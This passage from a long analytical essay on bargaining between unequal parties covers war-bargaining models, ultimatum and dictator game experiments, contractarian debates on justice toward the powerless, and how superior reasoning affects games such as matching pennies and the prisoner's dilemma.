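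| What a war would cost S | Asking for 75 gets S | Asking for 90 gets S, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 25 farms | 75 | 67.5 |
| 5 farms | 75 | 77.5 |

If war is expensive, S asks for 75 and W always agrees. If war is cheap, S asks for 90, and W refuses half the time. S is better off when war is cheap, but someone who only counted successful threats would conclude the opposite.

We therefore can't tell from the record whether weak states resist powerful ones more stubbornly than they would resist anyone else making the same demand. Researchers would need to compare threats that involved similar demands and targets with similar amounts to lose.

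### When distrust changes the price

A strong side that can't keep its promises will lose something as a result, but this may not lead to war. Suppose S will make another demand next year, over a second valley worth 80% as much to both sides as the first. If a soft W gives up 90 farms now, it reveals that it is soft, and S will take the equivalent of 90 next time too. If it fights instead, it can pass for tough, and S will ask for only 75 next time. Fighting now would therefore save a soft W the equivalent of 12 of the first valley's farms next year, so it will hand over at most 78 farms in the first valley.

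S cannot believably promise to forget what it learns. But it can ask for 78 farms at the start instead of 90, and a soft W will accept. According to the formulas in Sechser's chapter, if S would lose five farms by fighting a war, it takes this gamble whenever the chance that W is tough is below 60%. The limit is the same when the two sides meet only once. Because W can't trust S, S gets 12 fewer farms from a soft W, but war is no more likely.

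Debs reaches the same conclusion in a model where S makes an offer in each of two periods, and a war can end in either a decisive victory or a stalemate. War occurs under the same conditions whether or not S can bind itself to repeat its first offer. When S can't bind itself, W expects harsher terms later and asks for more at the start.

Debs also questions the assumption behind *Goliath's Curse* that the weaker side sees another dispute as more likely than the stronger side does. In most theories of reputation, the stronger side worries more about the future because it has more commitments to protect. The Athenian envoys on Melos reasoned this way, as did American leaders who feared that if one country fell to communism, others would follow.

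According to Debs, unequal sides go to war because a decisive victory saves the winner from making concessions later. This tempts S to make harsh demands when it is unsure how well W can fight. If W knows it is fragile, it will accept poor terms because it fears an early collapse. S therefore has more to gain by demanding them, but W may prove sturdier than S hoped.

We can use Debs's formulas to see how much this matters. Suppose 80% of wars against a fragile W are decisive, and S wins 90% of those. Against a sturdy W, 40% are decisive, and S wins 60% of those. War costs each side 5% of the yearly prize. With only one year to bargain over, S risks war if it thinks W has less than about a 10% chance of being sturdy. A second year, worth 90% as much, raises that limit to about 21%, whether or not S can bind itself. Most of the increase comes from having more to win, which would tempt S even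 if the two were equally strong. The rest comes from a fragile W's fear of collapse.

The effect disappears if S knows how well W can fight and is unsure only about how much W minds the costs. Winning a war then gives S no greater advantage over a soft W than over a tough one.

Debs also shows how both sides can rationally think they have a way to win. The stronger side hopes the weaker will collapse in the first battle, while the weaker side hopes to survive it and find the stronger unwilling to go on. In 1941, for example, the American economy was more than four times the size of Japan's. Japanese officials thought it almost impossible to make the United States surrender, but hoped that early victories might turn American opinion against the war.

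### Promises when power is shifting

A weaker party that doesn't trust a promise can protect itself by asking for more in advance. This fails when the most the stronger party can offer now would not make up for what the weaker party will lose later.

Suppose S and W are dividing a valley that will yield 100 sacks a year for ten years. If they go to war, each side uses up 50 sacks and the winner gets the valley's entire yield. W has a 40% chance of winning this year, but S is building a road that will reduce that chance to 5% from next year on.

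If W fights now, it can expect 350 sacks, which is 40% of 1,000 minus its costs of 50. If it waits, S will leave it at most 95 sacks from the remaining nine harvests, which is 5% of 900 plus the 50 that a war would cost S. Even if S gave W this year's entire harvest, W would have only 195, so it fights.

Both sides would prefer a deal in which W gets 40 sacks every year. W would have 400 instead of 350, and S would have 600 instead of the 550 it can expect from the war. But once the road is finished, S could get 540 sacks by keeping its promise and 805 by breaking it and fighting. W can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe the promise.

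This is a *commitment problem*. The political scientist Robert Powell stated the general condition for it in 2006. War is unavoidable if the rise in what one side can get by fighting is larger than what the two sides together would save by keeping the peace. Ignoring any preference for earlier harvests, the condition in the valley is

805 − 550 > 1,000 − 550 − 350.

The left side, 255, is greater than the right side, 100, so there is a war. If the road reduced W's chance of winning no lower than 35%, S could make W an acceptable offer. War becomes unavoidable once W's chance of winning next year falls below about 22%.

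A weak side that is growing stronger is in danger for the same reason. Suppose W's chance of winning were about to rise from 5% to 40%. S could expect 900 sacks from a war now and at most 690 if it waited, so it would attack. W would promise not to use its new strength, but S would have no reason to believe it. Debs adds that war is more likely if the rising side starts out weaker, for a given rise in power, because the other side can get more by attacking now.

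A slow decline may not cause a war. If W's chance fell by five percentage points a year, the first year's loss would be worth about 45 sacks to it, less than the 100 that a war would cost the two sides together. Each year S could ask for a little more, and W would do better to give way than to fight. W could end up almost as weak as under the road scheme without fighting having made sense in any year.

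### Keeping the power to retaliate

Whether Powell's condition holds depends on how much damage W can still do after its chances of winning have fallen. If W could be sure of doing 300 sacks' worth of damage next year, S would leave W up to 345 sacks from the later harvests, even though W had only a 5% chance of winning. If S also left W enough of this year's harvest, W would have no reason to fight now.

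Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue that even a large, sudden shift in power is not enough to cause a war. Peace fails only if the two sides can't credibly threaten to make an attack damaging enough to deter it. In their model, a war is a series of battles, and the two sides can negotiate after each one. Each battle destroys some of both sides' resources and may cause one side to collapse. A side that attacks an unprepared opponent runs no risk of collapsing in that battle.

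A threat to fight a long war is hard to believe because both sides want peace as soon as the first battle is over. Suppose the stronger side, S, would gain 30 from a surprise attack and lose 10 in each battle. The weaker side, W, could deter S by threatening to fight at least four battles, if S believed the threat. But S knows that W would rather settle after the first one. S therefore expects to gain 30 and lose only 10, so it attacks. If W can do serious damage only by fighting for a long time, it has to convince S that it won't accept a reasonable peace offer early on.

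Fighting can eventually solve this problem by destroying so much that another attack isn't worthwhile. By then, both sides may be worse off than if they had given up the whole prize at the start. The argument helps explain why wars over shifting power don't always end with one side destroyed. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 of which ended short of total military victory.

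The ability to do moderate harm may also help keep the peace. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, model a rising power whose intentions are uncertain. They find that limited conflict, in which states impose moderate costs on each other, can prevent a larger war and make promises easier to believe. That would give W a reason to keep some means of doing moderate damage, provided S can't destroy them all in a raid.

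### Unequal strength in the laboratory

Experimental evidence is mixed on whether inequality itself makes people fight. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014), in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, had pairs of players compete for a prize they could not divide. Before spending anything on the contest, they could agree to toss a coin instead. In theory, evenly matched players should agree to the coin toss, while a much stronger player should refuse and fight. Having the option reduced conflict between evenly matched players, though it didn't end it. It also reduced conflict between very unequal players, which the theory had not predicted.

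Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017), in *Balance of Power and the Propensity of Conflict*, compared two ways of bargaining. When players could only accept or reject a proposal from outside, conflict was about as likely whatever the balance of power. When they made their own demands, conflict was more likely between unequal players. Stronger players got larger shares, but neither side could be sure how much the other would demand, and this uncertainty caused fewer breakdowns in bargaining between equal players.

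The experiments differ on whether inequality matters when the players don't set the terms themselves. In theory, it should matter with a coin toss, because the coin gives the stronger player only an even chance, however strong it is. In the experiment with outside proposals, inequality made no difference. In both experiments, unequal players often accepted a ready-made settlement, which suggests that a weaker side may do better with a mediator or a customary rule than by haggling. But an agreement ended the dispute in both, so no player had to wonder whether a stronger one would keep its word.

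## What the stronger side does when the weaker has no recourse

In those contests even the weaker player could fight. In other experiments, economists and psychologists gradually take away the weaker player's power to punish, until it can rely only on the stronger player's goodwill. The results give some idea of how much a weak party gets because the other side fears retaliation, and how much it would get anyway.

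### When refusing hurts both players

The usual starting point is the *ultimatum game*. One player, S, receives some money and proposes how to split it with a stranger, W. If W accepts, they split it that way, and if W refuses, both get nothing. Suppose S offers 10 out of 100. W can cost S 90 by refusing, but has to give up 10 to do it. If W cared only about money, W would accept 10, or even 1, and if S knew this, S would offer 1.

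*More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that, in practice, S typically offers 40 to 50% of the money, which W almost always accepts. W refuses smaller offers more often and hardly ever accepts much less than 20%. Because of these refusals, S earns most by offering about 40% or half.

W's threat therefore works, although W would lose money by carrying it out. The villagers with the sluice needed an automatic gate to make a threat like this believable, but here ill feeling seems to be enough. In a model that combines moral concerns with feelings about other people's payoffs, Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) shows that players refuse a positive offer only if they have some spite, meaning they will pay to make someone else worse off. Moral concern raises the lowest offer they will accept, but can't make them refuse by itself. Tempers also cool with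 time, and in one experiment that Güth and Kocher describe, players who had to wait before answering refused fewer unfair offers.

Since generous offers pay, the ultimatum game can't tell us whether S is being fair or just careful.

### Taking away the veto

The *dictator game* is the same, except that W cannot refuse, so S has no selfish reason to give anything. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred experiments and found that 64% of dictators gave something. The average gift, counting those who gave nothing, was 28% of the money.

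The two games differ in two ways, because a refusal in the ultimatum game costs both S and W their money. *From Ultimatum Bargaining to Dictatorship* (Güth and Huck, 1997) separated these effects by adding a game in which W's refusal cancels only S's payoff and another in which it cancels only W's. Each participant played all four games, always in the same role.

| What W can do by refusing | Cost to S | Cost to W | How generous the offers were |
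|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel S's payoff only | all of it | nothing | most generous |
| Cancel both payoffs (ultimatum game) | all of it | all of it | second |
| Nothing (dictator game) | nothing | nothing | third |
| Cancel its own payoff only | nothing | all of it | least generous |

The top half of the table fits the theory of threats. W can punish S in both games, but punishing costs W nothing in the first, so S has more reason to expect it there. The lowest offers W would accept followed a similar order, although many players gave inconsistent answers, such as accepting one offer and refusing a better one.

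The bottom half is harder to explain. W can't hurt S in either game, so a selfish S would give nothing in both. Yet S gave less when W could reject its own share than when W could do nothing. Perhaps the right to say no makes W seem partly responsible for the outcome, even if saying no achieves nothing. In the 1995 experiment that inspired this one, Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick found that nearly all pairs reached the selfish outcome when W could reject only its own share, compared with about 30% in the ultimatum game.

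Güth and Huck also gave the stronger player a chance to cheat. Only that player knew whether the sum to divide was large or small, so a player with the large sum could have offered half of the small one and looked fair. Stronger players generally did not do this, which suggests that some of their generosity was sincere.

A veto is also worth less to someone who can't see what they are vetoing. Güth and Kocher describe a game in which W has to accept or refuse without knowing the offer. In the first experiment of this kind, S offered less than in the ultimatum game but more than in the dictator game. A selfish W should always accept, since it can't lose by accepting and may gain. A few players still refused in a later experiment. Some of them seem to have done so to keep players in S's position from being sure that a low offer would be accepted.

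### A little power or none at all

Suleiman (1996), in *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game*, varied how much of the money a refusal destroys. If S proposes to keep 80 and give W 20, and a refusal destroys half, W's refusal leaves S with 40 and W with 10. This is the ultimatum game when a refusal destroys everything and the dictator game when it destroys nothing.

Suppose S expects W to accept 40 but refuse 10. If S offers 40, it keeps 60. If S offers 10 and W refuses, S keeps 45 when refusal destroys half of the money and 81 when it destroys a tenth. S does better with the lower offer whenever refusal destroys less than a third of the money, even though W may be just as angry as when it destroys half.

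Suleiman's later article *Economic Harmony* (2017) gives his average offer in the ordinary ultimatum game as 41.8%. Güth and Kovács (2000), in *Why do people veto?*, report that his dictators gave 28%. They also report that the stronger side offered about 50% more when refusal destroyed at least 80% of the money than when it destroyed 20% or less. But offers did not fall steadily as the weaker side lost power. The stronger side gave more when the weaker side had no veto than when it could destroy 20% of the money.

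Handgraaf and colleagues (2008), in *Less power or powerless?*, found the same pattern in a modified ultimatum game. S offered less as the balance of power shifted in its favour, but more again once W had no power. They attributed the rise to S feeling responsible for the welfare of a completely powerless W, while still seeing a weak W as an opponent. Players in W's position did not expect this. They preferred more power to less, and especially wanted to avoid having none.

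Güth and Kovács got a different result. They ran five sessions of 16 people each at the University of Debrecen in Hungary. Each pair had 3,000 forints (about $12) to divide. W also received 1,500 forints and could bid for a veto. If W did not get the veto, the pair played the dictator game.

| Share of the money a refusal destroys | Average offer, first round | Most that W would pay for the veto, on average |
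|---|---|---|
| All | 36% | 381 forints |
| Two thirds | 28% | 513 forints |
| One third | 25% | 613 forints |
| None | 12% | |

The average offer fell at every step, and the players without a veto did worst. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier results, because even the weakest veto in Debrecen destroyed a third of the money, and Suleiman's dip came when a veto destroyed only a fifth. W also had money of their own. If S counted that too, even the dictators left W with about 40% of their combined money. S may also have felt less sympathy for people who could have bought protection but hadn't bid enough.

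Many players in W's position seem to have misjudged what a veto was worth. On average they would pay least for the strongest one, although it brought the best offers. In the first round they expected a dictator to give them 34%, nearly three times what dictators gave. Güth and Kovács suggest that some may have preferred a weaker veto because they knew they would refuse a poor offer and wanted to destroy less money when they did. The lowest offers they would accept averaged between 42 and 44% of the money, whichever veto they had. That makes some sense, because a weaker veto reduces the cost of refusing by the same proportion for W and S.

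If Handgraaf and colleagues are right, a token ability to retaliate may be worse than none, because the stronger side then thinks strategically but has nothing to fear. This is a poor reason for a weak party to give up that ability, because in Debrecen the average offer to the weaker side fell by half when it lost the last third of its veto.

### How far the generosity stretches

Dictators give much less when nobody is watching. *Economic Harmony* mentions an experiment with double anonymity, in which not even the experimenters could tell who had given what, and the dictator kept everything in 70% of the games. When Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators see who the recipient was and learn a little about them, the average gift rose to about half.

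In most dictator games, S can only give money or keep it. Zhang and Ortmann re-examined Engel's data in 2014 and confirmed most of his results, but found that S gave less when it could also take money from W. Games that allow taking are more realistic, since a powerful party can usually take what the weaker one already has.

Some dictators respond to need. Traub, Schwaninger and Paetzel told dictators the recipients' income, welfare payments and travel time to the laboratory, and how much the recipients said they needed. They classified 139 of the 246 dictators (57%) as sensitive to need. Dictators gave more when a recipient's income supported the request. That helps a W who can prove its need to someone willing to consider it, but more than two in five of these dictators were not classified as sensitive to need.

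Powerless bystanders do badly when S has to satisfy someone else. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment by Güth and Eric van Damme in which S divided money among itself, a W with a veto, and a third player who had no say. Neither S nor W seemed to care much about the third player, although a later experiment, run through a newspaper, found some concern for that player. In an experiment by the economist Veronika Grimm and her colleagues, one person divided money between two groups, and a committee had to approve the split. A group needed a seat on the committee to get a significant share, and the split was balanced only if both groups had a veto.

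These players were also dividing small sums. In northeast India, Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran ultimatum games for as much as 1,600 hours' pay, and refusals of low offers nearly disappeared at the highest stakes. Few people would turn down several months' wages out of pride, even if a student might turn down two dollars. If S knows this, W's anger protects W much less when there is a lot to lose.

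Having power over someone for half an hour is also different from being a powerful person. *Power, distress, and compassion* (2008) describes a study in which pairs of people told each other about experiences that had made them suffer. Those who generally felt more powerful reported less distress and less compassion as they listened. This was a correlation, so power may not have caused the difference, but it is a reason to doubt that the sense of responsibility Handgraaf and colleagues found would last.

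The players were people, often students at the same university, and any of them could have drawn the other role. Other capable agents may not share in the same way. According to Güth and Kocher, chimpanzees behave much more like the selfish players of economic theory, although researchers have repeatedly seen monkeys share fairly.

### Hobbes and Hume on equality

A dictator who keeps everything breaks no rule of the game. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone with the same power outside the laboratory would act unjustly by keeping everything.

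Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal in the way that matters most, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Nobody is strong enough to feel safe, so everyone has a reason to make peace and accept limits on what they may do. Hobbes added that even if people only think they are equal, they will refuse to make peace on any other terms, so others have to treat them as equals anyway.

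Hobbes also argued that God's right to rule comes from irresistible power, not from our gratitude for having been created. A human being with such power, he thought, would have had no reason to give up the right to rule everyone else at will. He held that even people who promise to obey a conqueror in return for their lives are obliged to keep their word.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume asks us to imagine rational creatures who live among us but are so much weaker, in body and mind, that they could never make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. Hume thought we would have a duty of humanity to treat them gently, but no duties of justice toward them. They could own nothing against our will, since "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

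This follows from Hume's view of what justice is for. By justice he mainly meant the rules of property and promises, which he thought people keep because everyone is better off when they do. He argued that such rules would be pointless if there were plenty of everything, or if people loved strangers as much as themselves. They would also be pointless between us and these creatures, because we would gain nothing by limiting ourselves.

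Hume thought animals plainly had no recourse against humans. His human examples are less clear. He wrote that Europeans' great superiority over American Indians had tempted them to imagine that the Indians had no recourse either, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that the Europeans were wrong, perhaps because the Indians could and did fight back. It leaves open what Hume would have said if they had been right. He also wrote that men, when united, are strong enough to keep women in something like slavery, but that women usually manage to break up the alliance.

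### Justice as a bargain

David Gauthier worked out the modern version of this position in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show that people with no concern for one another would still find it rational to accept moral limits. He argued that people known to keep their agreements can join profitable arrangements that exclude everyone else. It is therefore in a person's interest to become someone who keeps fair bargains with others who do the same, even when cheating would bring more on a given occasion.

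Gauthier thought a fair bargain could not start from threats. He required each party to give up whatever it had gained by making the other worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other. This requirement is close to the no-contact baseline, and it would rule out the café owner's payments to the men who threatened to break her windows.

Gauthier defends this requirement with a story about masters and slaves. Suppose the masters take 60 from the slaves each year and spend 20 on guards, whose violence costs the slaves another 10. The masters propose to dismiss the guards if the slaves will keep handing over the 60 voluntarily. Both sides would gain, so the slaves agree. But once the guards have gone, the slaves have no reason to keep paying, and they stop. In his view, people will willingly keep only agreements that do not rest on past coercion.

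The story's conclusion depends on the masters having given up their power. If they could bring the guards back overnight without losing anything by it, the freed slaves would have to keep meeting the masters' demands. Gauthier accepts this. He says that when people are unequal, one of them may benefit most by coercing the other, and that his theory then gives that person no reason to stop. He also says that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

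### The people it leaves out

Brian Barry called this family of theories "justice as mutual advantage" in *Theories of Justice* (1989), and thought it failed as an account of justice. Most people believe that justice matters most when one side is at the other's mercy. A theory in which justice stops applying at that point seems to describe something else, such as a truce, which lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it.

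Barry preferred "justice as impartiality", in which fair rules are those that nobody could reasonably reject if everyone were looking for terms that all could accept. "I could take it from you anyway" is not a reason that the other person has to respect, so bargaining power does not affect which rules are fair. For example, a slave could reasonably reject slavery no matter how many guards the master has.

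Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that the problem lies in social contract theory itself, not just in Gauthier's version. Its theorists, she said, confuse who chooses the rules with whom the rules are for. They imagine rough equals agreeing on terms for themselves, so anyone who could not take part is left out or has to wait for charity. She applied this criticism to people with disabilities, people in poor countries and animals.

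Her most important target was John Rawls, who did far more than Gauthier to remove bargaining power. Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own talents or social position, so that nobody could exploit an advantage. But he assumed that they could all contribute to society over a normal life, and he put off the question of what they owe to people who can't.

One of Nussbaum's examples is Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay. Sesha is affectionate and loves music, but she has severe physical and mental disabilities and will never repay in work what her care costs. Nussbaum thinks a society owes Sesha a decent life because of what she needs to live with dignity, regardless of what others gain from her. Nussbaum argues that people can cooperate out of love, compassion and a wish to live justly, so a theory of justice need not assume that they cooperate only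 for their own advantage.

### How contractarians reply

Contractarians can answer that they never meant to describe the whole of morality. Gauthier was looking for the part that even someone without sympathy would have reason to accept. People who love a disabled child will do much more than that part requires, which is consistent with his theory. But the weak then depend, like Hume's imaginary creatures, on the kindness of people who are free to withdraw it.

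Some philosophers try to extend the agreement's protection to the weak. Christopher Morris argued in 1991 that people who care about others can insist on protection for them when they make their own bargain. Parents, for example, could refuse any agreement that allowed others to harm their children. But this protects only those who have powerful friends, so a much-loved pet might end up with stronger rights than a friendless stranger.

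People who are strong now may also want insurance. Anyone can have a stroke or a disabled child, so it may be in everyone's interest to support those who do. This gives us no reason to support Hume's creatures, because we know we will never become one of them.

In *Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable* (2011), Peter Vanderschraaf offers a more ambitious reply, arguing that a system of mutual advantage does not have to reserve its benefits for those who contribute. Suppose each able person gains 10 a year from cooperation and pays 3 to support people who can never give anything back. Anyone who stops paying loses the others' cooperation. Stopping would save 3 but lose 10, so even a selfish person keeps paying, although the recipients could not punish anyone.

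This shows that self-interest can sustain protection for the powerless, but not that it will. In the same society, a rule that required no support for them would also be stable, and every able person would be 3 better off. Something other than self-interest has to explain why people adopt the more generous rule. The protection also lasts only if the strong need one another. A single party that dominated everyone and needed nobody's cooperation could stop supporting the powerless and lose nothing.

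### Having no reason to bargain and owing nothing

The dispute conflates two claims. One is that S has no self-interested reason to bargain with a W that can neither hurt nor help it. The other is that S owes such a W nothing. Parents have nothing to gain by bargaining with a newborn, but they owe it a great deal. The café owner owes nothing to the men who threaten her windows, but she has an excellent reason to bargain with them.

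The second claim follows from the first only if people have no duties except those they benefit from accepting. Gauthier believed something like this about the part of morality that reason can demand of everyone. Hume disagreed, because he thought we should treat others humanely even where justice doesn't require it. Barry and Nussbaum go further and consider what we owe the powerless a matter of justice.

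Winning this argument would give W no leverage. If Barry is right, the Athenians wronged the Melians, but that did not make the siege any harder on Athens. W would still need S to care, or someone else to step in. Many people who play the dictator in laboratory games do seem to care, and some recent authors ask whether a very powerful AI might be built to care about people in a similar way.

The stronger party is also a poor judge of what it owes, because it gains by deciding that it owes nothing. The Europeans in Hume's example persuaded themselves to abandon humanity as well as justice. Güth and Kocher describe a much milder form of this bias in the ultimatum game. When players won the right to make the offer by doing better in a quiz, they became less willing to share equally, and their idea of a fair split shifted in their own favour.

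## When one side can out-think the other

So far S has been stronger because it has more soldiers, more money or less to lose. It could also be stronger because it reasons much better than W and can predict W's moves. Depending on the game, that advantage can range from useless to almost decisive.

### What a player can guarantee

In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin at the same moment. If the coins match, S wins a penny from W, and if they differ, W wins a penny from S. If W always shows heads, or follows a pattern S can work out, it loses a penny every round. But if W tosses a fair coin instead of choosing, S has an even chance of winning whatever it shows, so S's intelligence doesn't help. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, S can show heads every round, and W loses a fifth of a penny a round on average.

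A player's *security level* is the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself, whatever the other player does. In matching pennies, W's security level is zero if it can toss a fair coin in secret. If S can predict W's every move, the best W can guarantee is a loss of one penny a round.

In other games the security level depends on what each side is able to do. Suppose W smuggles goods past S's customs post. A load earns W 100 by river and 60 over the hills, but nothing if it meets S's only patrol. W can guarantee itself an average of 37.5 a trip by choosing at random, with a 37.5% chance of taking the river and a 62.5% chance of taking the hills. W then averages 0.375 × 100 if the patrol watches the hills and 0.625 × 60 if it watches the river, both of which equal 37.5. W has to use the better route less often because S has more reason to watch it.

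This guarantee gives W leverage. Suppose every unit W earns costs S a unit in lost duty, and the patrol costs S another 5 a trip. S would then pay up to 42.5 a trip for W to stop smuggling, and W would accept no less than 37.5. If S can predict W's route, W earns nothing, and S would pay only the 5 it saves on the patrol. A second patrol would also leave W with nothing, even if S couldn't predict the route.

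### Machines of unequal size

People are bad at making up random sequences, and W may not always have a coin to toss. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied players who can use chance only before the game starts. Each player picks a machine, at random if it likes, and the machine then plays every round. A machine has a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the other side's move determines the next state. More states allow a more complicated plan. For example, a machine with three states can repeat the sequence heads, heads, tails.

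Ben-Porath's theorem is about zero-sum games, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. As both machines grow, S benefits in the limit from having the larger one only if its size grows exponentially with the size of W's. If S's machine has only the square or cube of W's number of states, S's advantage shrinks to nothing.

In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman gives a proof in which W tosses a coin 100 times before the game and builds a machine with 100 states that plays the list of results over and over. Suppose S's machine has 1,000 states. Its state at the start of each repetition determines how it will respond over the next 100 rounds. Because the list is random, S could not have designed any state to fit it. From a given state, S's machine has about one chance in 25,000 of winning 70 or more of the 100 rounds. The chance that any of the 1,000 states does so well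 is under 4%, so S will probably never win 70 rounds in any repetition of the list, however long the game lasts.

Longer lists protect W against far larger machines. If W has 1,000 states and S has a trillion, the chance that S ever wins 63% of a repetition is below 1%.

S can still win with a big enough machine. Neyman describes one that guesses W's list, tries another guess whenever W departs from it, and predicts every move once a guess fits. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found that in matching pennies, if W has k states, S needs about 2^k states to predict nearly all of W's moves. That is about a billion states if W has 30, and a 31-digit number if W has 100. They left open how long S would need to work out W's moves.

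These numbers make W look safer than it is. A notebook with room for 100 yes-or-no entries can be in 2^100 different states, so an opponent who takes notes already has the exponentially larger machine. They could copy down W's list the first time through, notice when it starts again, and win nearly every round after that. To prevent this, W needs a very long list or, better, a coin it can keep tossing.

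The theorem also assumes that both sides know the rules and that nobody can change them, so S can only show heads or tails. Outside such a game, a better reasoner may find moves W never considered, such as putting a mirror behind W's chair or bribing whoever supplies the coins. It might also deceive W about the rules. Much of the advantage of greater intelligence probably lies in finding moves like these, and tossing a coin does not protect W from them.

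Most dealings are not zero-sum. Neyman shows that in other games, too, W gets at least roughly its security level in any equilibrium, unless S's machine is exponentially larger. But when the two sides can gain a lot by cooperating, W may get little more than its security level while S takes most of the gains.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

The best-known game of this kind is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In a single round, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to the other's earlier moves, and most theorists thought this prevented either from forcing an unfair split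 on the other.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved otherwise. Call the extortioner S and the other player W, although the two have the same moves and the same payoffs. After each round, S cooperates with a probability that depends only on what both players just did. By choosing the right probabilities, S can ensure that its average gain over 1, the payoff when nobody cooperates, is a fixed multiple of W's. If S wants three times as much as W, the relation between their average payoffs is

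s_S − 1 = 3(s_W − 1),

and it holds whatever W does. One set of probabilities that works is below.

| Previous round | S earned | W earned | S's chance of cooperating next | Change from what S just did | S's gain over 1, minus three times W's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only S cooperated | 0 | 5 | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only W cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
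| Neither cooperated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, so if S has just cooperated and will do so again with probability 22/26, the change is −4/26. Over a long game, S can't keep becoming more cooperative or less, so the changes must average zero. S has chosen its probabilities so that each change is 1/26 of the figure to its right. Those figures must therefore average zero too, so S's average gain is three times W's.

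W can choose how much both of them earn, but not how they share it.

| How often W cooperates | How often S cooperates | S's average payoff | W's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Half the time, at random | 29% | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Never | 0% | 1 | 1 |

W does best by always cooperating, but it then earns 1.91 a round instead of the 3 it would get if S always cooperated too. S can't keep raising its demands forever, because W needs some reason to cooperate. If S insists on ten times W's gain, S can earn at most 4.13 a round and W at most 1.31.

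S doesn't have to be especially clever to do this. It needs to remember only one round, and Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory would not help W. But S does have to stick to its strategy. If W adjusts its play towards whatever earns it more, S can set its probabilities and leave them unchanged, and W will end up cooperating.

A W that understands what S is doing can also refuse to cooperate until S offers better terms, which turns the game into an ultimatum game. Refusing lowers W's payoff by 0.91 a round and S's by 2.73, so W has a good chance of success if S is paying attention and can change its strategy. If S has stopped paying attention, W loses by refusing and gains nothing.

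### How people respond to extortion

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment with 60 students at two German universities. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told whether their opponent was a person. Some programs were extortionate. Others were generous, meaning they encouraged cooperation but never earned more than their partner in the long run. In theory, all the students would have earned the most by always cooperating.

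The extortionate programs beat every student they played. Students who faced the harsher of the two made about €7.65 from the game on average, while the program made the equivalent of €11.52. But students cooperated in only 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs, compared with 68% against the generous ones, and a third of those facing extortion never cooperated in the last ten rounds. Cooperating ten percentage points less often against the harsher program cost a student 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. As a result, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

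It seems to matter a lot whether people think they are resisting a person. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students, telling half of them that they were playing a computer. Some games lasted 60 rounds and others 500. Generosity still earned more when the students didn't know what they were playing. When they knew it was a computer, the two strategies did about equally well in short games, but in long games extortion earned 2.94 points a round against 2.26 for generosity. The students in those long games cooperated with the extortioner about 68% of the time, and more as the game went on. Punishing a program makes little sense if it can't feel ashamed or change its mind, and 500 rounds gave the students time to learn that.

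Some people also extort others themselves when they have the power to. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) let one player in each group replace a partner. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 became extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents a round, while the other 16 earned 22.1 and the extortioners' partners earned 16.1. Extortion is harder between equals. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people often attempted it, but succeeded only in games where giving in to extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down.

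### When it helps to understand less

Extortion works on a player that can learn what benefits it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling pointed out that a threat has no force against someone who can't understand it or can't do what it demands, so a limited mind can be an advantage in bargaining. A robber can frighten a clerk into opening a safe, but gains nothing by threatening a clerk he knows doesn't have the combination. Similarly, a sign threatening trespassers with a fine will keep people out of a garden, but not goats, because they can't understand it.

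Being unable to understand threats protects W only against threats, because the gardener can still put up a fence or shoot the goats. It also rules out bargains. He can't offer the goats cabbage leaves in return for leaving the beans alone, although both sides might gain. The inability is therefore most useful to W when S would lose a lot by using force. When S would lose little, W just misses the chance to give in before S uses force.

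Limited reasoning can also make cooperation easier. If two players know that a prisoner's dilemma will last exactly 100 rounds, both have a reason to defect in the last one, because nobody can punish them afterwards. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the 99th round, and so on back to the first. But if the players act through machines, a machine too small to count to 100 can't be set to defect only in the last round. Neyman shows that players can sustain cooperation if their machines are limited in size, even if the limit is very large.

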